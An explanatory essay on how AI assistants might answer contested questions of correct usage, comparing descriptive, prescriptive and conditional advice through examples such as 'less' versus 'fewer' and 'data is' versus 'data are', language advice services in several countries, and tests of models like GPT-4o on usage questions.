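# How AI assistants should answer contested questions of correct usage

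## What people ask when they ask what is correct

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that answer questions and carry out requests in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a system trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. People ask these assistants about language itself, such as whether a word takes a hyphen, whether a sentence is grammatical, or which of two past tenses to use. Linguists call these metalinguistic questions. People ask about manners in much the same words. Many of these questions have a plain answer. Others concern contested usage, meaning forms that competent users or recognised authorities disagree about. In those cases an assistant has to report the disagreement, pick a side, or find out what the user needs the form for.

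Long before AI assistants existed, people took questions about correct usage to dictionaries, usage guides and schoolteachers. Several European countries also pay for a language advice service, whose staff answer such questions from the public. Leskelä, Larsson and Korhonen (2025), in *Frågor och svar i språkrådgivningen*, compared the Finnish-language advice services of Finland and Sweden and found far fewer questions than in earlier surveys. They list AI tools such as ChatGPT among the causes, along with free online dictionaries, better search engines and Wikipedia.

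### Five meanings of "correct"

People use the word "correct" for at least five different things.

1. A codified norm permits the form. A codified norm is a rule in an official dictionary or similar authority that some community treats as binding. Jensen (2026), in *Language consultations of the Danish Language Council*, mentions callers who ask for the past tense of *sværge* ("swear"). The answer is that *svor* and *sværgede* are both correct.
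2. The form is grammatical in a given variety, a form of a language that belongs to a place or group, such as Nigerian English or African American English. *He don't never come here no more*, an example from the linguist Geoffrey Pullum (2019), in *Formalism, grammatical rules, and normativity*, follows the grammar of many working-class varieties. It breaks the grammar of standard English, the standard variety being the one that schools, publishers and official bodies treat as the norm.
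3. A house style requires the form. *The Economist* tells its writers not to split infinitives, that is, not to put an adverb between *to* and its verb as in *to boldly go*. The same entry, which Pullum (2017), in *The Usage Game*, quotes, calls the ban pointless.
4. The form suits the register, the level of formality and the kind of occasion. *Whom should I contact?* fits a formal letter and sounds stiff in a text message to a friend.
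5. Other people accept the behaviour as good manners. Licking your knife at the table fails here.

A form can be correct by one standard and incorrect by another, so a bare "yes, that's correct" may be true and still mislead. Suppose a new writer at *The Economist* asks an assistant about *to boldly go* and is told that split infinitives are good English. The answer is accurate about grammar, but the editor will still send the sentence back.

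Pullum puts table manners and grammar in the same broad family. Both are normative, meaning that a statement about what is correct, unlike a statement in geology, gives someone a reason to do one thing rather than another. Neither needs a rulebook. On the telephone, the person who picks up speaks first and the caller normally ends the conversation. Nobody laid down these rules, but people notice at once when someone breaks them. Speakers of an unwritten dialect likewise notice when someone breaks the rules of its grammar, though nobody laid those down either.

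### Describing and prescribing

An assistant gives a descriptive answer when it reports who uses a form, where, how often and how others react to it. It gives a prescriptive answer when it tells the user which form to choose. For example, reporting that writers use both *cow's milk* and *cows' milk* is descriptive, and telling the user to write *cow's milk* is prescriptive.

Many people who ask what is correct want a prescriptive answer. When Pullum wrote about this pair and declined to say which form was correct, commenters looked for a difference in meaning that would make only one of them right. He also cites the writer Ben Yagoda, who published one article on grammar rules worth following and a companion piece on supposed errors that nobody needs to worry about. The first drew 677 comments and 20,000 shares on Facebook, while readers almost totally ignored the second. Two articles are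 weak evidence, but designers of assistants should expect some impatience with "both are fine".

Pullum rejects a more serious complaint about description, that if linguists only record what people say, then whatever people say must be right. He calls this the "Everything Is Correct" view, and it fails because native speakers slip. However many people say "it's on the, umm, the sideboard", *the umm the sideboard* is still not an English noun phrase. He also rejects the opposite view, "Nothing Is Relevant", on which the rules stand however many speakers ignore them, because only what speakers of English say, write and accept could make them rules of *English*.

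Correctness conditions are the conditions that an expression must meet to be well formed in a particular language or dialect. For example, when a negative phrase opens a statement in English, the auxiliary verb comes before the subject: *Never before had I seen such things*, not *Never before I had seen such things*. Linguists have to discover these conditions from evidence, and they can state them too loosely or too strictly. A rule that lets *up* stand on either side of the object is too loose, because it allows *rip up it* as well as *rip up the certificate*. A rule that *only* must stand directly before the word it limits is too strict, because it excludes sentences like Oscar Wilde's "I have only been married once". Pullum found sentences of the same kind in each of the first three classic works he picked at random.

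Pullum uses a distinction from the philosopher John Searle to explain how such a condition can separate right from wrong without telling anyone what to do. Constitutive rules define an activity, so someone who moves a knight six squares straight up the board is no longer playing chess. Regulative rules govern an activity that would exist without them, so a marathon runner who knocks down a rival has broken a rule but is still running a marathon. Pullum takes the rules in a descriptive grammar to be constitutive. They determine what belongs to a variety but leave open whether anyone ought to speak it. Prescriptivists, on his account, treat the rules of grammar as regulative and want other people to change their behaviour.

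Pullum (2018), in *The Perennial Difficulty of Defining What ‘Descriptive’ Means in Grammar*, reports a long dispute with a colleague who thinks that descriptions of grammar contain hidden advice. The colleague argues that a foreign learner who is told that English verbs take an *-s* after *he* or *she* will hear an instruction. Pullum answers that a man who shows you the plans of his summerhouse is not telling you to build one like it. The colleague also points out that millions of English speakers never add the *-s*, and that the rule implies they are wrong. Pullum replies that nobody could even state the difference between the two dialects without first describing the normal practice in one of them, and that describing one does not disparage the other.

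These replies seem right for a grammar book but weaker as answers to a question. Someone who asks an assistant "is this correct?" usually means to act on the reply, and will take "not in standard English" as advice however neutrally the assistant phrases it. Pullum partly accepts this, since he grants that a learner who takes an accurate description as a recommendation will be well served, because it describes the language the learner wants. But that depends on the assistant describing the variety the user wants, and users often don't say which one that is.

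A second gap concerns who counts as a competent speaker. In a column for The Chronicle of Higher Education, Pullum argues that claims about correctness can only be based on the usage of competent speakers. It is easy to make the mistake of counting only speakers of the standard variety. People who hold to standard language ideology do this because they believe that the standard variety is correct in itself and that other varieties are faulty versions of it, a bias that language models can also pick up. Pullum avoids this mistake, noting that varieties with double negatives work as standard Italian and Polish do, where repeated negatives reinforce each other. But his argument shows only that every variety has correct and incorrect usage, not which variety an answer should describe.

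### What people ask in practice

The Danish Language Council (Dansk Sprognævn), the state body that sets Danish spelling, logs every question it receives by telephone. In 2023 it took 5,144 enquiries. In Jensen's breakdown, 26% of the questions concerned punctuation, 19% orthography (spelling, capitals, hyphens and the like) and 17% syntax. Word forms and vocabulary made up 8% each and meaning 6%. The council classed just 2% as questions about linguistic variation.

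Most of these questions are routine. Callers who ask about the codified parts of the language typically want to know what is correct, and perhaps why, and the staff answer promptly. Conversations with a historical, political or ideological side take longer, and Jensen names English loanwords, swearing and gender-neutral terms as favourite topics. The council can prescribe only spelling and punctuation, so it can neither demand nor forbid the gender-neutral pronoun *hen*, to the dismay of callers who would like a language police. The percentages are based on the number of questions, not the time spent on them, so they understate how much of the work goes into the hard cases.

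The mix of questions has changed considerably over the decades. Orthography accounted for 40% of the questions in a survey from 1984–85, about twice its present share, and Jensen attributes the fall in simple spelling questions to the online dictionary. Punctuation rose from 5% in 1975 to 26%. People look up what a dictionary can settle and telephone about the rest. In its annual report, *Årsberetning 2025* (2026), Dansk Sprognævn likewise found that telephone enquiries fell for the second year running and that its advice was most in demand where a dictionary entry gives no immediate answer. An assistant presumably receives both sorts of question, since typing a question to it takes no more effort than looking up a word.

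Finland's service gets a similar mix of questions. In 2023, 34% were about spelling, 24% about grammar and 21% about word use. One person wanted to know whether *Microsoft Teams* needs a colon before a Finnish case ending. Another, proofreading a translated novel, asked whether the Finnish words for "the West" and "Western countries" always start with a small letter. The mix is quite different in Sweden, where Finnish is a minority language. Leskelä and colleagues found that 53% of the questions there asked for the Finnish equivalent of a Swedish term. The first difficulty for speakers of a minority language may be that they don't know any word for what they want to say.

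The people who call these services are not a cross-section of the public. The typical Danish caller is a professional woman between 30 and 60 with a question from work, a profile that fits 60–70% of callers, and some want the council's word in writing to convince a boss. Learners turn up more on internet forums. Behzad, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *ELQA*, gathered more than 70,000 questions about English, with their answers, from two forums on the Stack Exchange network, one of them meant for learners. To see what people were asking, they sorted 100 random questions by hand, which makes the shares rough:

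| What the user wants | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| To know whether something is correct, or which of several options is | about 38% |
| A word or phrase for a given meaning | about 20% |
| The meaning of an expression | about 19% |
| A grammatical analysis, such as whether a word is a verb or an adjective | about 11% |
| Something else, such as pronunciation or word history | about 10% |

One learner in the largest group asked whether to write *on my own way* or *in my own way* when describing how they help their friends. Behzad and colleagues note that "correct" in such questions can mean grammatical, idiomatic, stylistically appropriate or true to the intended meaning. They add that sometimes several of the options a user offers are right, and sometimes none are. "Which one is correct?" implies that exactly one is, and an assistant that accepts this will sometimes have to call a correct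 option wrong.

The same team tested language models on the collection. Raters found answers from GPT-3, a 2020 model, as well formed as human answers, but scored them 3.70 for validity, against 4.49 for the top-rated human answers. Schneider and Anastasopoulos (2026) note in *Speaking of Language* that today's leading models have not had the same test, so the gap may well have closed.

### Settled, dependent and contested questions

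An assistant can decide how to answer partly by asking how much people would still disagree about a form if the user said which language variety, publication or occasion it was for.

A question is settled if every norm the user could plausibly have in mind gives the same answer. *Rip up it* is wrong in both British and American English, whether the user is writing for a newspaper or a friend. A settled question can have two right answers, as with the Danish verb *sværge*, as long as nobody with standing disputes either one.

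Other questions depend on variety or style. *Have you a pen?* is older British English, *Have you got a pen?* is the normal British form today, and *Do you have a pen?* is the normal American one. Pullum says nobody who uses any of these is wrong or using poor style. Once the user names the variety, the question has a definite answer. The same is true of a hyphen that one magazine requires and another omits, once the user names the magazine.

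Contested questions stay open even when the user says what kind of English they want and who will read it. Suppose the user wants formal standard English for a general readership and asks about splitting an infinitive. Among the guides that Pullum collects, *The New York Times Manual of Style and Usage* (1999) concedes that grammarians accept the construction, but advises against it because it irritates many readers, and allows it where no graceful alternative exists. *Gwynne's Grammar* (2011) tells writers to avoid it altogether, except possibly for special effect. Pullum thinks avoiding it does harm, and quotes a sentence from *The Economist* about groups "receiving cash from abroad publicly to label" themselves foreign agents, where *publicly* seems at first to go with *receiving*. These authorities would still disagree if the user gave more detail.

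*Language prescriptivism* (Kostadinova, 2018) lists the usage problems in a database of English usage guides and how many guides cover each one. A high number is a reason to check for disagreement, but not proof of it, since the guides may all give the same advice.

Questions also move from one class to another. The 1918 and 1959 versions of *The Elements of Style*, the American writing manual, did not mention *hopefully* in the sense of "I hope". Another usage book condemned it in 1966, and by 1972 the manual called it silly. Codified norms also change. In December 2025 Dansk Sprognævn changed the norm for 65 entries in the official dictionary, so an assistant that learned Danish from older text may confidently state a superseded rule.

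One topic can raise both settled and contested questions. Danish writers may put a comma before a subordinate clause, the so-called start comma, and they often have trouble with it. The council has campaigned for years for rules that let people leave it out, but most people who write Danish insist on keeping it, and Jensen suspects that it has become a mark of prestige. The current official rules on the start comma are settled, but people still disagree about whether Danes would be better off without it. An office worker who asks where the comma goes in a letter needs the rule, and an assistant that replied with the controversy would make the rule seem uncertain. If someone asks whether the start comma is worth keeping, an assistant that only recited the rule would make a contested question seem settled.

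## Whether to describe, prescribe or give conditional advice

When a form is contested, an assistant can describe the disagreement, prescribe one of the forms, or give conditional advice by recommending a form for a stated audience, variety or purpose. Dictionary makers, columnists and language advisers were arguing over these policies long before AI assistants existed, often about small examples. Suppose a supermarket manager asks whether the express checkout sign should read "10 items or less" or "10 items or fewer".

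Many people learn at school that *fewer* goes with things you can count (*fewer apples*) and *less* with things you can't (*less water*). You can count items, so by this rule the sign needs *fewer*. But Merriam-Webster's *'Fewer' and 'Less'* traces *less* with countable things back well over a thousand years, and the rule only to the critic Robert Baker's 1770 book on English usage. Baker gave it as a matter of taste, remarking that people mostly use *less* of a number, "where I should think Fewer would do better" (quoted in Sesquiotic's *One fewer thing to fuss about*, 2019). Merriam-Webster says *less* is now the usual choice on checkout signs and in phrases like *250 words or less*, but *made less mistakes* is rare in writing and usually best avoided.

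People still feel strongly about this. When the British chain Tesco decided to reword its signs in 2008, The Christian Science Monitor's *Fewer items, less controversy in the checkout line* (2008) counted 10,917 words of reader comments under a 293-word newspaper story. WNYC's *'Fewer' Or 'Less?'* (2014) reports an online poll of 8,390 people, of whom 40.6% called the *less* sign an intolerable error and 59.4% thought that only "the fussiest of fussbudgets" would worry about it. People chose whether to take part and had only those two exaggerated options, so the poll shows that plenty of people object, but not what share of shoppers do.

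### Describing

The main argument for describing is that claims about usage are claims of fact, and the people who issue rulings have seldom checked them. In *Still more on less*, a Language Log post on the Tesco affair, a linguist asks people how they know what *fewer* means, and gets either blank incomprehension or an appeal to some authority. The linguist proposes looking instead at what educated and practised writers and speakers do. By that test, a form is standard if a significant number of them use it, even if many others avoid it, so both signs are standard English.

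A second argument concerns respect for speakers. Žaucer and Marušič (2009), two linguists who helped to run an online advice service, make it for Slovenian in *Jezikovno svetovanje, praksa in ideali*, under the name "democratic consulting". They worry that if there is an office that knows what is right, ordinary speakers may conclude that they don't know their own language. Bare rulings make this worse, and in time, they say, speakers become so timid that they depend on the advice.

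A democratic consultant therefore explains why each form exists, what pattern it follows, who uses it and what the user gains or loses by departing from the norm. The aim, as Marušič and Žaucer (2011) describe it, is to equip speakers to decide for themselves. Any form that the grammar of some variety of Slovenian produces, including a colloquial or dialect form, counts as legitimate in principle, although a speaker who uses a colloquial form in a formal setting has to deal with the reaction. The national service that Slovenia's Fran Ramovš Institute has run since 2012 takes this approach, and Vranjek Ošlak, in *How Effective is AI as a Language Consultant?*, has since judged ChatGPT by the same principles.

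Žaucer and Marušič object to how Québec's French-language office treats the verb *quitter* ("leave"). Some people in Québec use it without an object, as English speakers do with *leave*. The office calls this wrong because, it says, the verb always takes an object in modern French, which is plainly untrue of the French these people speak. Žaucer and Marušič would have described the new use, mentioned the English parallel, given some frequency figures and added that not everyone accepts it. They praise Italy's language academy, the Accademia della Crusca, for its answer to a reader who asked whether *cioccolata* and *cioccolato* differ. The academy traced the word's history, checked dictionaries and searched a text collection.

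The Danish Language Council takes a similar view of everything outside spelling and punctuation. Jensen says its principles are tolerance and pragmatism, because the language belongs to the whole community. If asked, the council will suggest a Danish word for an English one, then wait to see whether people use it. Danes adopted *folkesundhedsvidenskab* for "public health" but not *e-post* for "e-mail". Description can also change what the council prescribes. Callers kept asking whether to add a *-t* to certain adverbs, as in *han var rigtig(t) bange* ("he was really afraid"), so the staff studied what people write and then adjusted the guidance in the 2024 edition of the official dictionary.

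A descriptive answer to the supermarket manager might run:

> Most shops write "10 items or less", and a minority write "10 items or fewer". English writers have used *less* with countable things for over a thousand years, but many teachers and usage guides accept only *fewer* here, and some customers will think *less* is a mistake. Other people find *fewer* stiff.

This answer is accurate and not condescending, but the manager still doesn't know which wording to print on the sign. Kostadinova notes that people who consult usage guides tend to care more about getting practical advice on a choice they are unsure of than about how language works. Defenders of description can reply that the answer includes how customers react, and that a competent adult can decide from there. That works when the facts favor one wording, but here they give reasons for both, and the answer doesn't indicate how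 much weight each reason deserves.

A descriptive answer that left out how people react to a usage would be worse and less accurate. deBoer makes this point in *Descriptivism Self-Negates on Multiple Levels*, drawing on experience teaching writing at universities. Many people and institutions enforce rules about language, so a true account of how English works has to include them. Even if a college stops marking students down for grammar, employers and Harvard Law School may still do so.

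### Prescribing

Someone who asks which form to use is asking for a decision, and an adviser who knows the subject better can give one. A ruling can also protect people from readers who judge them. The usage writer R. L. Trask, for example, tells readers that they must master the difference between *lie* and *lay* "if you want to be regarded as literate". He is predicting how other people will react, and he may well be right. Immigrants and ambitious native speakers in nineteenth-century America bought books of language advice to get on in society, as Kostadinova describes, and a list of correct forms was more useful to them than an essay on variation.

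In some settings a ruling is the only sensible answer. Danish public institutions have to follow the official spelling dictionary. Pilots and air traffic controllers use a restricted form of English because a misunderstanding could kill people.

A prescriptive answer to the manager might be:

> Put "10 items or fewer". You can count items, and *fewer* is the word for things you can count.

The manager can order the sign straight away and would be following precedent. Oxford University Press (2008) reports that the columnist William Safire was proud of persuading the Safeway supermarkets to switch from *less* to *fewer*.

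The second sentence of the answer is the problem because it presents Baker's preference as a fact about English. Treating that preference as a rule also gives bad results elsewhere. If the manager applies it to the next sign, the wording will be delivery "in 7 days or fewer". Casagrande (2023), in *A Word, Please*, points out that "fewer than 10 miles away" suggests a whole number of miles, and that a shopper who takes one thing out of an overfull basket has *one less item*, not *one fewer item*. In Language Log's *Stupid less/fewer automatism at the WSJ*, Pullum quotes a sentence about football games from *The Wall Street Journal*: "Fewer than half of them have been decided by 10 points or fewer." He blames an editor who applied the rule without listening to the result.

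A prescriptive answer doesn't have to make this mistake. "Put *fewer*, because some customers complain about *less*" is still a ruling, and the reason is true. Pullum writes in The Chronicle of Higher Education that the stereotypical prescriptivist also holds false beliefs about what the rules are, but an adviser can give a ruling without holding such beliefs.

Even so, somebody has to choose which ruling to give. An assistant could just as well tell the manager to put *less*, on Merriam-Webster's evidence. It might seem safer to follow the usage guides, but they often disagree with each other. Smith (2024), in *Determining Levels of Prescriptivism in American English Usage Guides*, a study for technical writers and editors, took eight of the usage problems that such guides cover most often and looked up each one in 11 guides that deal with American English. Two raters, one of them Smith,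 scored the advice from 1 to 4. A score of 1 meant that the guide rejected the traditional rule and approved of breaking it anywhere, and 4 meant that it upheld the rule everywhere. Scores of 1 to 2 counted as "prescription-breaking". Two guides each skipped one problem, which left 86 ratings, and 31 of them (36.05%) were prescription-breaking. The averages for six of the problems were:

| Usage problem | Average score |
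|---|---|
| *I* for *me*, as in *between you and I* | 3.50 |
| *lay* for *lie* | 3.41 |
| *less* for *fewer* | 3.32 |
| *different to* or *different than* for *different from* | 2.64 |
| *they* for one person | 2.50 |
| *none* with a plural verb | 1.45 |

Nearly every guide allows *none are*, but guides disagree about *different than*, so the answer a user gets on the second depends on which guide is consulted. *The Elements of Style* averaged 3.56 across the problems it covers, and Merriam-Webster's usage dictionary averaged 1.81. A guide's advice can also change between editions. Patricia O'Conner's *Woe Is I* called singular *they* a mistake in 2009, but the 2019 edition accepts it after words like *somebody*.

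This is a small sample, and the scoring took some judgement. The raters gave the same score about 71% of the time and came within one point of each other 94% of the time. Each guide got a single score for the whole problem of *less* and *fewer*, so near-agreement on the rule can hide disagreement about the case the user has in mind. The guides look almost unanimous because none scored below 2.5, but one that upheld the rule in general and made an exception for checkout signs would still score high. Merriam-Webster's usage dictionary scored above 2.5, although the same publisher's web page prefers *less* on the sign.

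Bryan Garner, an American lexicographer whose guide rules for "10 items or fewer", has tried to show readers how contested each ruling is. Garner, in *Garner's Usage Tip of the Day*, sets out a "language-change index" of five stages:

1. Rejected: only a small minority uses the form, like *conundra* for *conundrums*.
2. Widely shunned: many people use it, but it remains unacceptable in standard usage, like *phenomena* as a singular.
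3. Widespread but...: even many well-educated people use it, though careful writers avoid it, like *chaise lounge* for *chaise longue*.
4. Ubiquitous but...: nearly everyone uses it and a few die-hards object, like *quality* to mean "of high quality".
5. Fully accepted: everyone uses it apart from a few eccentrics, like *viewpoint* for *point of view*.

An assistant could borrow this idea. "Use *fewer*, though most people no longer insist on it" tells the user much more than "use *fewer*". But the stages are Garner's own estimates, as Columbia Journalism Review points out, and The Millions' *English in the Real World* (2023) observes that the right stage isn't always clear. The stages also combine how many people use a form with whether people considered careful approve of it.

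A bigger problem is that the index treats every variant as a new form on its way to acceptance. Garner's first stage includes dialect forms that persist among a minority, so the index labels a form "rejected" even when a community has used it for centuries and still accepts it. In an interview, *Tracking the tide of language change*, Garner describes stage 1 more bluntly as the point where "an arrant mistake crops up". An assistant that used the index for questions about regional or minority varieties would be applying standard language ideology in numerical form.

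### Conditional advice

Conditional advice is meant to recommend a usage without claiming that the recommendation holds everywhere. Anne Curzan, a professor of English at the University of Michigan, takes a similar approach in her usage guide *Says Who?* (2024). She writes that most people who care about words have both an inner "grammando", who wants to correct everyone, and an inner "wordie", who enjoys watching the language change. Wordies still learn the rules and where they came from, then decide in each context whether to follow them.

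Curzan's guide is permissive because she doesn't think standard English has any special claim to correctness. Publishers Weekly's review of *Says Who?* gives the example of *hisself*, which follows the pattern of *myself* and *yourself* better than *himself* does. On this view, people with power chose the standard, which didn't make it more logical.

Curzan also thinks that correction can silence people, even when it isn't hostile. As a graduate student, Curzan heard a friend say "They sell energy bars there anymore", using "anymore" to mean "nowadays". Curzan exclaimed with delight that the friend used a construction from the textbooks. The friend froze, and the conversation soon ended.

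When it comes to the express lane, Curzan gives the material for a conditional answer in Mejia (2012), in *Less vs. fewer*, a short radio piece. For some speakers *fewer* simply feels more formal than *less*. The choice then depends on how formal the sign should be and who is going to read it:

> For an ordinary supermarket, I'd put "10 items or less". Most shops have it and nobody will misread it. Some customers may tell you it's a mistake. "10 items or fewer" would avoid that and is also good English, though a bit more formal. In a letter or a job advert, I'd write *fewer* before a plain plural, as in "fewer staff".

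This is longer than the ruling, but the manager can stop reading after the first sentence. The last sentence helps prevent the opposite mistake of concluding that *less* works everywhere.

The serious objection is that conditional advice can keep the prestige form in place while denying that it is any better. For example, the advice site Quick and Dirty Tips defends "10 items or less" signs, citing King Alfred, who wrote of "less words" in 888, and the linguist Mark Liberman, who found "or less" far more often than "or fewer" after phrases giving a number of votes. It asks readers to stop getting upset about the signs, but advises them not to write "10 items or less" themselves because it is too risky. It even tells them to avoid *one less banana*, which it considers correct, because some people will think it is wrong.

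Advice to avoid a suspect form is reasonable for each person who receives it. But if everyone follows it, readers rarely see the form in careful writing, so they continue to distrust it. An assistant that gave this advice to millions of users could do more than any columnist to sustain that distrust.

deBoer's point about employers applies here as well. An adviser who keeps quiet about a reader's prejudice leaves the prejudice where it was, and the user pays for it. A former writing tutor who commented on deBoer's essay had found a way of putting this to students, which was to teach the rules of professional writing as the rules of one game, without calling the students' own way of speaking wrong. The students were comfortable with that. They were already switching between styles when they talked.

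Conditional advice also favours the prestige form less when the adviser considers more than one kind of reader. Quick and Dirty Tips recommends against *less* because its advice is meant to satisfy the most easily annoyed reader. An adviser who thinks about ordinary shoppers will recommend *less* for the sign, and can mention that *fewer* has drawbacks too.

An adviser can also suggest wording that avoids the choice. Tesco adopted such wording, "Up to 10 items", which the Plain English Campaign, a pressure group, had proposed because it "avoids any debate" (Mitchell 2008). Some readers still wondered whether "up to 10" allows ten items or only nine, according to Language Log's post on the affair, which suggests "no more than 10 items" instead. Žaucer and Marušič distrust rewording for another reason. A Slovenian advice service was asked how to inflect a married couple's surname in a phrase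 about their golden wedding. It reworded the phrase without explaining the problem, which came back as soon as the new phrase had to go into a different grammatical case. Žaucer and Marušič accept rewording as an extra option if the adviser also explains the original choice, which seems right for an assistant too.

### Where the policies part

People who hold these views agree more than they acknowledge. deBoer, who admires the honesty of prescriptivists, concedes that rules such as the ban on split infinitives are only conventions. Žaucer and Marušič don't want anyone to give up the standard language, and they want speakers to know how others will react. Most of the remaining disagreement is about what the user wants and whether telling people to conform harms them.

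The wording of a question usually hints at what the user wants. Someone who asks "Which should I put on the sign?" probably wants a choice, while someone who asks "is *less* actually wrong?" probably wants to know about the language. Žaucer and Marušič think that an advice service should mainly educate people, even those who only wanted an answer, because each ruling given without an explanation makes people more dependent on the next. That could matter for an assistant that someone consults ten times a day, but it is a weak reason to delay a manager who needs one sign. An assistant can mostly avoid the conflict by giving the recommendation first and the explanation second, since users who want to learn can read on.

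Whether a rule does harm is a harder question, and the answer varies by rule. Smith describes rules that help readers, rules that make no difference, such as changing *towards* to *toward* for Americans, and rules that do damage, such as using *he* for people of any gender. The rule about *less* and *fewer* is nearly harmless unless someone applies it mechanically. Correcting *hisself* can do more harm, because the user may have grown up with it, and calling it wrong would then also be a judgment of how the user's family speaks.

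Žaucer and Marušič believe rulings of this kind weaken people's confidence in their own language, and deBoer believes students suffer when nobody teaches them the formal style. Both could be right, but neither offers measurements. deBoer draws on classroom experience, and Žaucer and Marušič say they had no room for even a basic quantitative analysis.

Because this evidence is limited, an assistant does best to recommend a form and base the recommendation on facts about readers. It could tell a job applicant, "Many employers will take *hisself* for a mistake, so *himself* is safer in your application." Saying that *hisself* isn't a word would lead the applicant to make the same change, but for a false reason.

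## Finding out what the norm is

An assistant that tells a job applicant "many employers will take *hisself* for a mistake" is making a claim about employers, and it needs evidence for that claim. There are four places to look, and it makes sense to start with the quickest:

1. Look for a codified norm that covers the user's case, and check its date.
2. Compare what several dictionaries and usage guides recommend.
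3. Search a corpus, a large searchable body of texts, to see how often people use each form in each region and register.
4. Find out how readers react to the form.

Few questions need all four steps. The current official rule is enough to settle where a comma goes in a Danish office letter. Choosing between *the data is* and *the data are* may take all four, because no official body decides English usage.

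### When the spelling rule is enough

In Hungary most questions stop at the first step. The Hungarian Academy of Sciences has overseen the country's spelling since 1832, and although nobody has a legal duty to follow its rules, many Hungarians treat them as beyond dispute. Ludányi (2024), in *The role of corpora in the work of the Language Consulting Service*, went through about 10,000 emails that the public had sent to the advice service of the Hungarian Research Centre for Linguistics since 2011, and counted how often the staff had used a corpus to answer:

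| Kind of question | Emails | Answered with a corpus | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | about 8,000 | 28 | about 0.35% |
| Everything else | about 2,000 | 96 | about 4.8% |

People who ask this service about spelling nearly always want to follow the academy's rules, so the staff tell them the rule rather than giving corpus figures, which would only show how many people break it.

The staff did search a corpus when there was no rule to report. Hungarian has no general principle for spelling new loanwords. The dictionary lists some only in their foreign spelling (*déjà vu*), some only in a Hungarian one (*szelfi*, "selfie") and some in both (*e-mail* and *ímél*). When someone asked whether to write *gamer* or *gémer* for a keen player of computer games, the dictionary didn't yet include the word, so the staff had to check what people were writing.

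They also searched when the rule seemed to have fallen behind usage. The older spelling dictionary gave only *kerekes szék*, two words literally meaning "chair on wheels", though people consistently wrote *kerekesszék* as one word for a wheelchair. The newer dictionary has both, with the two-word form for an office chair. The date belongs in the first step because an assistant that relied on the older edition would tell a hospital writing about wheelchairs to use the spelling for office chairs.

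Outside spelling, corpora helped most with competing forms of the same word and with questions about whether a word exists or where people use it. For example, an employee of an insecticide company asked whether *büdösbogár* ("stink bug"), the trade's everyday word for a pest, was suitable for customers. But the staff answered about 95% of the non-spelling questions without a corpus, since a good dictionary or grammar was often enough, and they never used a corpus for questions about politeness. These figures only describe what the staff did, and they may have used corpora less than they should have. They used them only occasionally before 2015, and more often after younger researchers joined.

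One of Ludányi's cases follows almost the whole procedure. A teacher asked the service to correct a former pupil who had written *el tervez jönni?* ("are you planning to come?"), with the verb for "plan" placed between the two parts of the verb for "come along". The staff first looked in descriptive grammars and found that the pattern matches the ordinary Hungarian future tense. They then searched a corpus of 1.5 billion words and found 43 examples, including 23 from the press, six from scientific writing and five from personal posts on social networks. An older collection, covering 1772 to 2010, had none. Ludányi concluded that the construction is recent and that the teacher was right to find it out of place in the most formal registers, though it may spread there.

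The conclusion about formality is plausible, but the counts for each register mean little unless they are divided by the amount of text in that register. If half the corpus is newspapers, about half the examples should come from newspapers even if the construction is equally common in every register. The conclusion about age is weaker. Forty-three examples in 1.5 billion words is about one in every 35 million, and the older collection contains only about 30 million words, so we would expect to find fewer than one example there even if Hungarians had always used the construction as often as they do now. An assistant with access to a corpus could easily make the same mistake and tell a user that a form is new when it is only rare.

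### "Data is" and "data are"

*Data* began as the plural of the Latin *datum*, and some writers still give it a plural verb. Others give it a singular verb, as they would *information*. Suppose a user writing a report asks an assistant which is correct.

English has no academy to rule on usage, but the user's employer may have a house style. Antidote (2019), a maker of writing software, explains that the Guardian tells its writers to treat *data* as singular, on the grounds that *datum* is too rare for *data* to count as its plural. Britain's Office for National Statistics recommends *data are*, according to Ludwig's *data is vs data are an intriguing dilemma with a surprising twist*. A user who writes for either has an answer, provided the guide is still current. Both institutions are British, so knowing that the user writes British English wouldn't settle the question.

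Dictionaries accept *data* as both singular and plural. The Merriam-Webster entry that Ludwig reproduces treats it either as a plural noun like *earnings*, used with *these*, *many* and *they*, or as a mass noun like *information*, used with a singular verb. Even as a plural, *data* is unusual because it doesn't take numbers, so people don't write *five data*. Macquarie Dictionary reports that in Australia the connection between *data* and *datum* is now "almost completely broken".

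The assistant can also firmly tell the user that it's fine to write either *this data is* or *these data are*, but that *these data is* mixes the two patterns and is wrong on either view.

Osborne's *Is it time to stop saying 'data are'?* compares the frequency of *data are* and *data is* using Google's Ngram Viewer, which charts how often a string of words appears in scanned books. In American books from 1970, *data are* was three times as frequent, but the two have since become about equally common. In Language Log's *The data are*, a linguist reports roughly equal numbers of each in articles from The Economist.

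The Economist figures exclude false matches that the Ngram figures include. A search for *data is* also picks up *the quality of the data is poor*, where the verb goes with *quality*, and a search for *data are* picks up *the sources of the data are unclear*. The Ngram collection also dates from 2012, so it doesn't cover later usage. Still, both sources suggest that the two forms are about equally common in edited English.

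An even split overall can hide a strong preference in each register. Antidote finds *data are* more often in technical and scientific work, where people collect and analyse many separate pieces of information, and *data is* far more often in everyday contexts. A scientist and a journalist could each correctly conclude that their own form is the usual one in the writing they read.

Evidence about readers is thinnest. The linguist on Language Log thinks that people now use the plural only to show that they know where the word came from, and that copy editors who insist on it check the verb but ignore other places where the rule should apply. So at least some readers find *data are* affected. The statistics office's rule suggests that others expect it. Nobody in these sources asked a sample of readers, and an assistant should be more cautious about reactions than about frequency. Its answer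 might be:

> For a report to general readers, I'd write "the data is". "The data are" is equally correct and more common in scientific writing, so it's the better choice for a journal article or if your organisation's style guide asks for it. Whichever you choose, it should stay consistent, as in "this data is" or "these data are".

The assistant doesn't need to mention The Economist or the Ngram Viewer unless the user asks, but it should be able to produce the evidence if they do. Models have had trouble doing this.

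### How well models look up the norm

Several groups have tested models on parts of this work. The models they name date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody seems to have repeated the tests on the leading models of late 2026. Newer models may well make fewer mistakes.

Vranjek Ošlak gave GPT-4o 30 questions that the public had sent to Slovenia's national advice service between January and June 2025, using the ChatGPT website, and compared its replies with those of the service's experts. None of the questions had a published answer yet, so the model couldn't copy one. Vranjek Ošlak prompted the model to follow the service's own approach, democratic consulting, and to consult the institute's dictionary portal, check earlier answers on related questions and link to them.

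All 30 replies addressed the question, and about 90% of the recommendations partly or fully matched the experts'. Word origins seemed to be the only topic the model couldn't handle. In one case it identified a question as really being about technical terminology and referred the user to the institute's terminology service, as a good adviser would.

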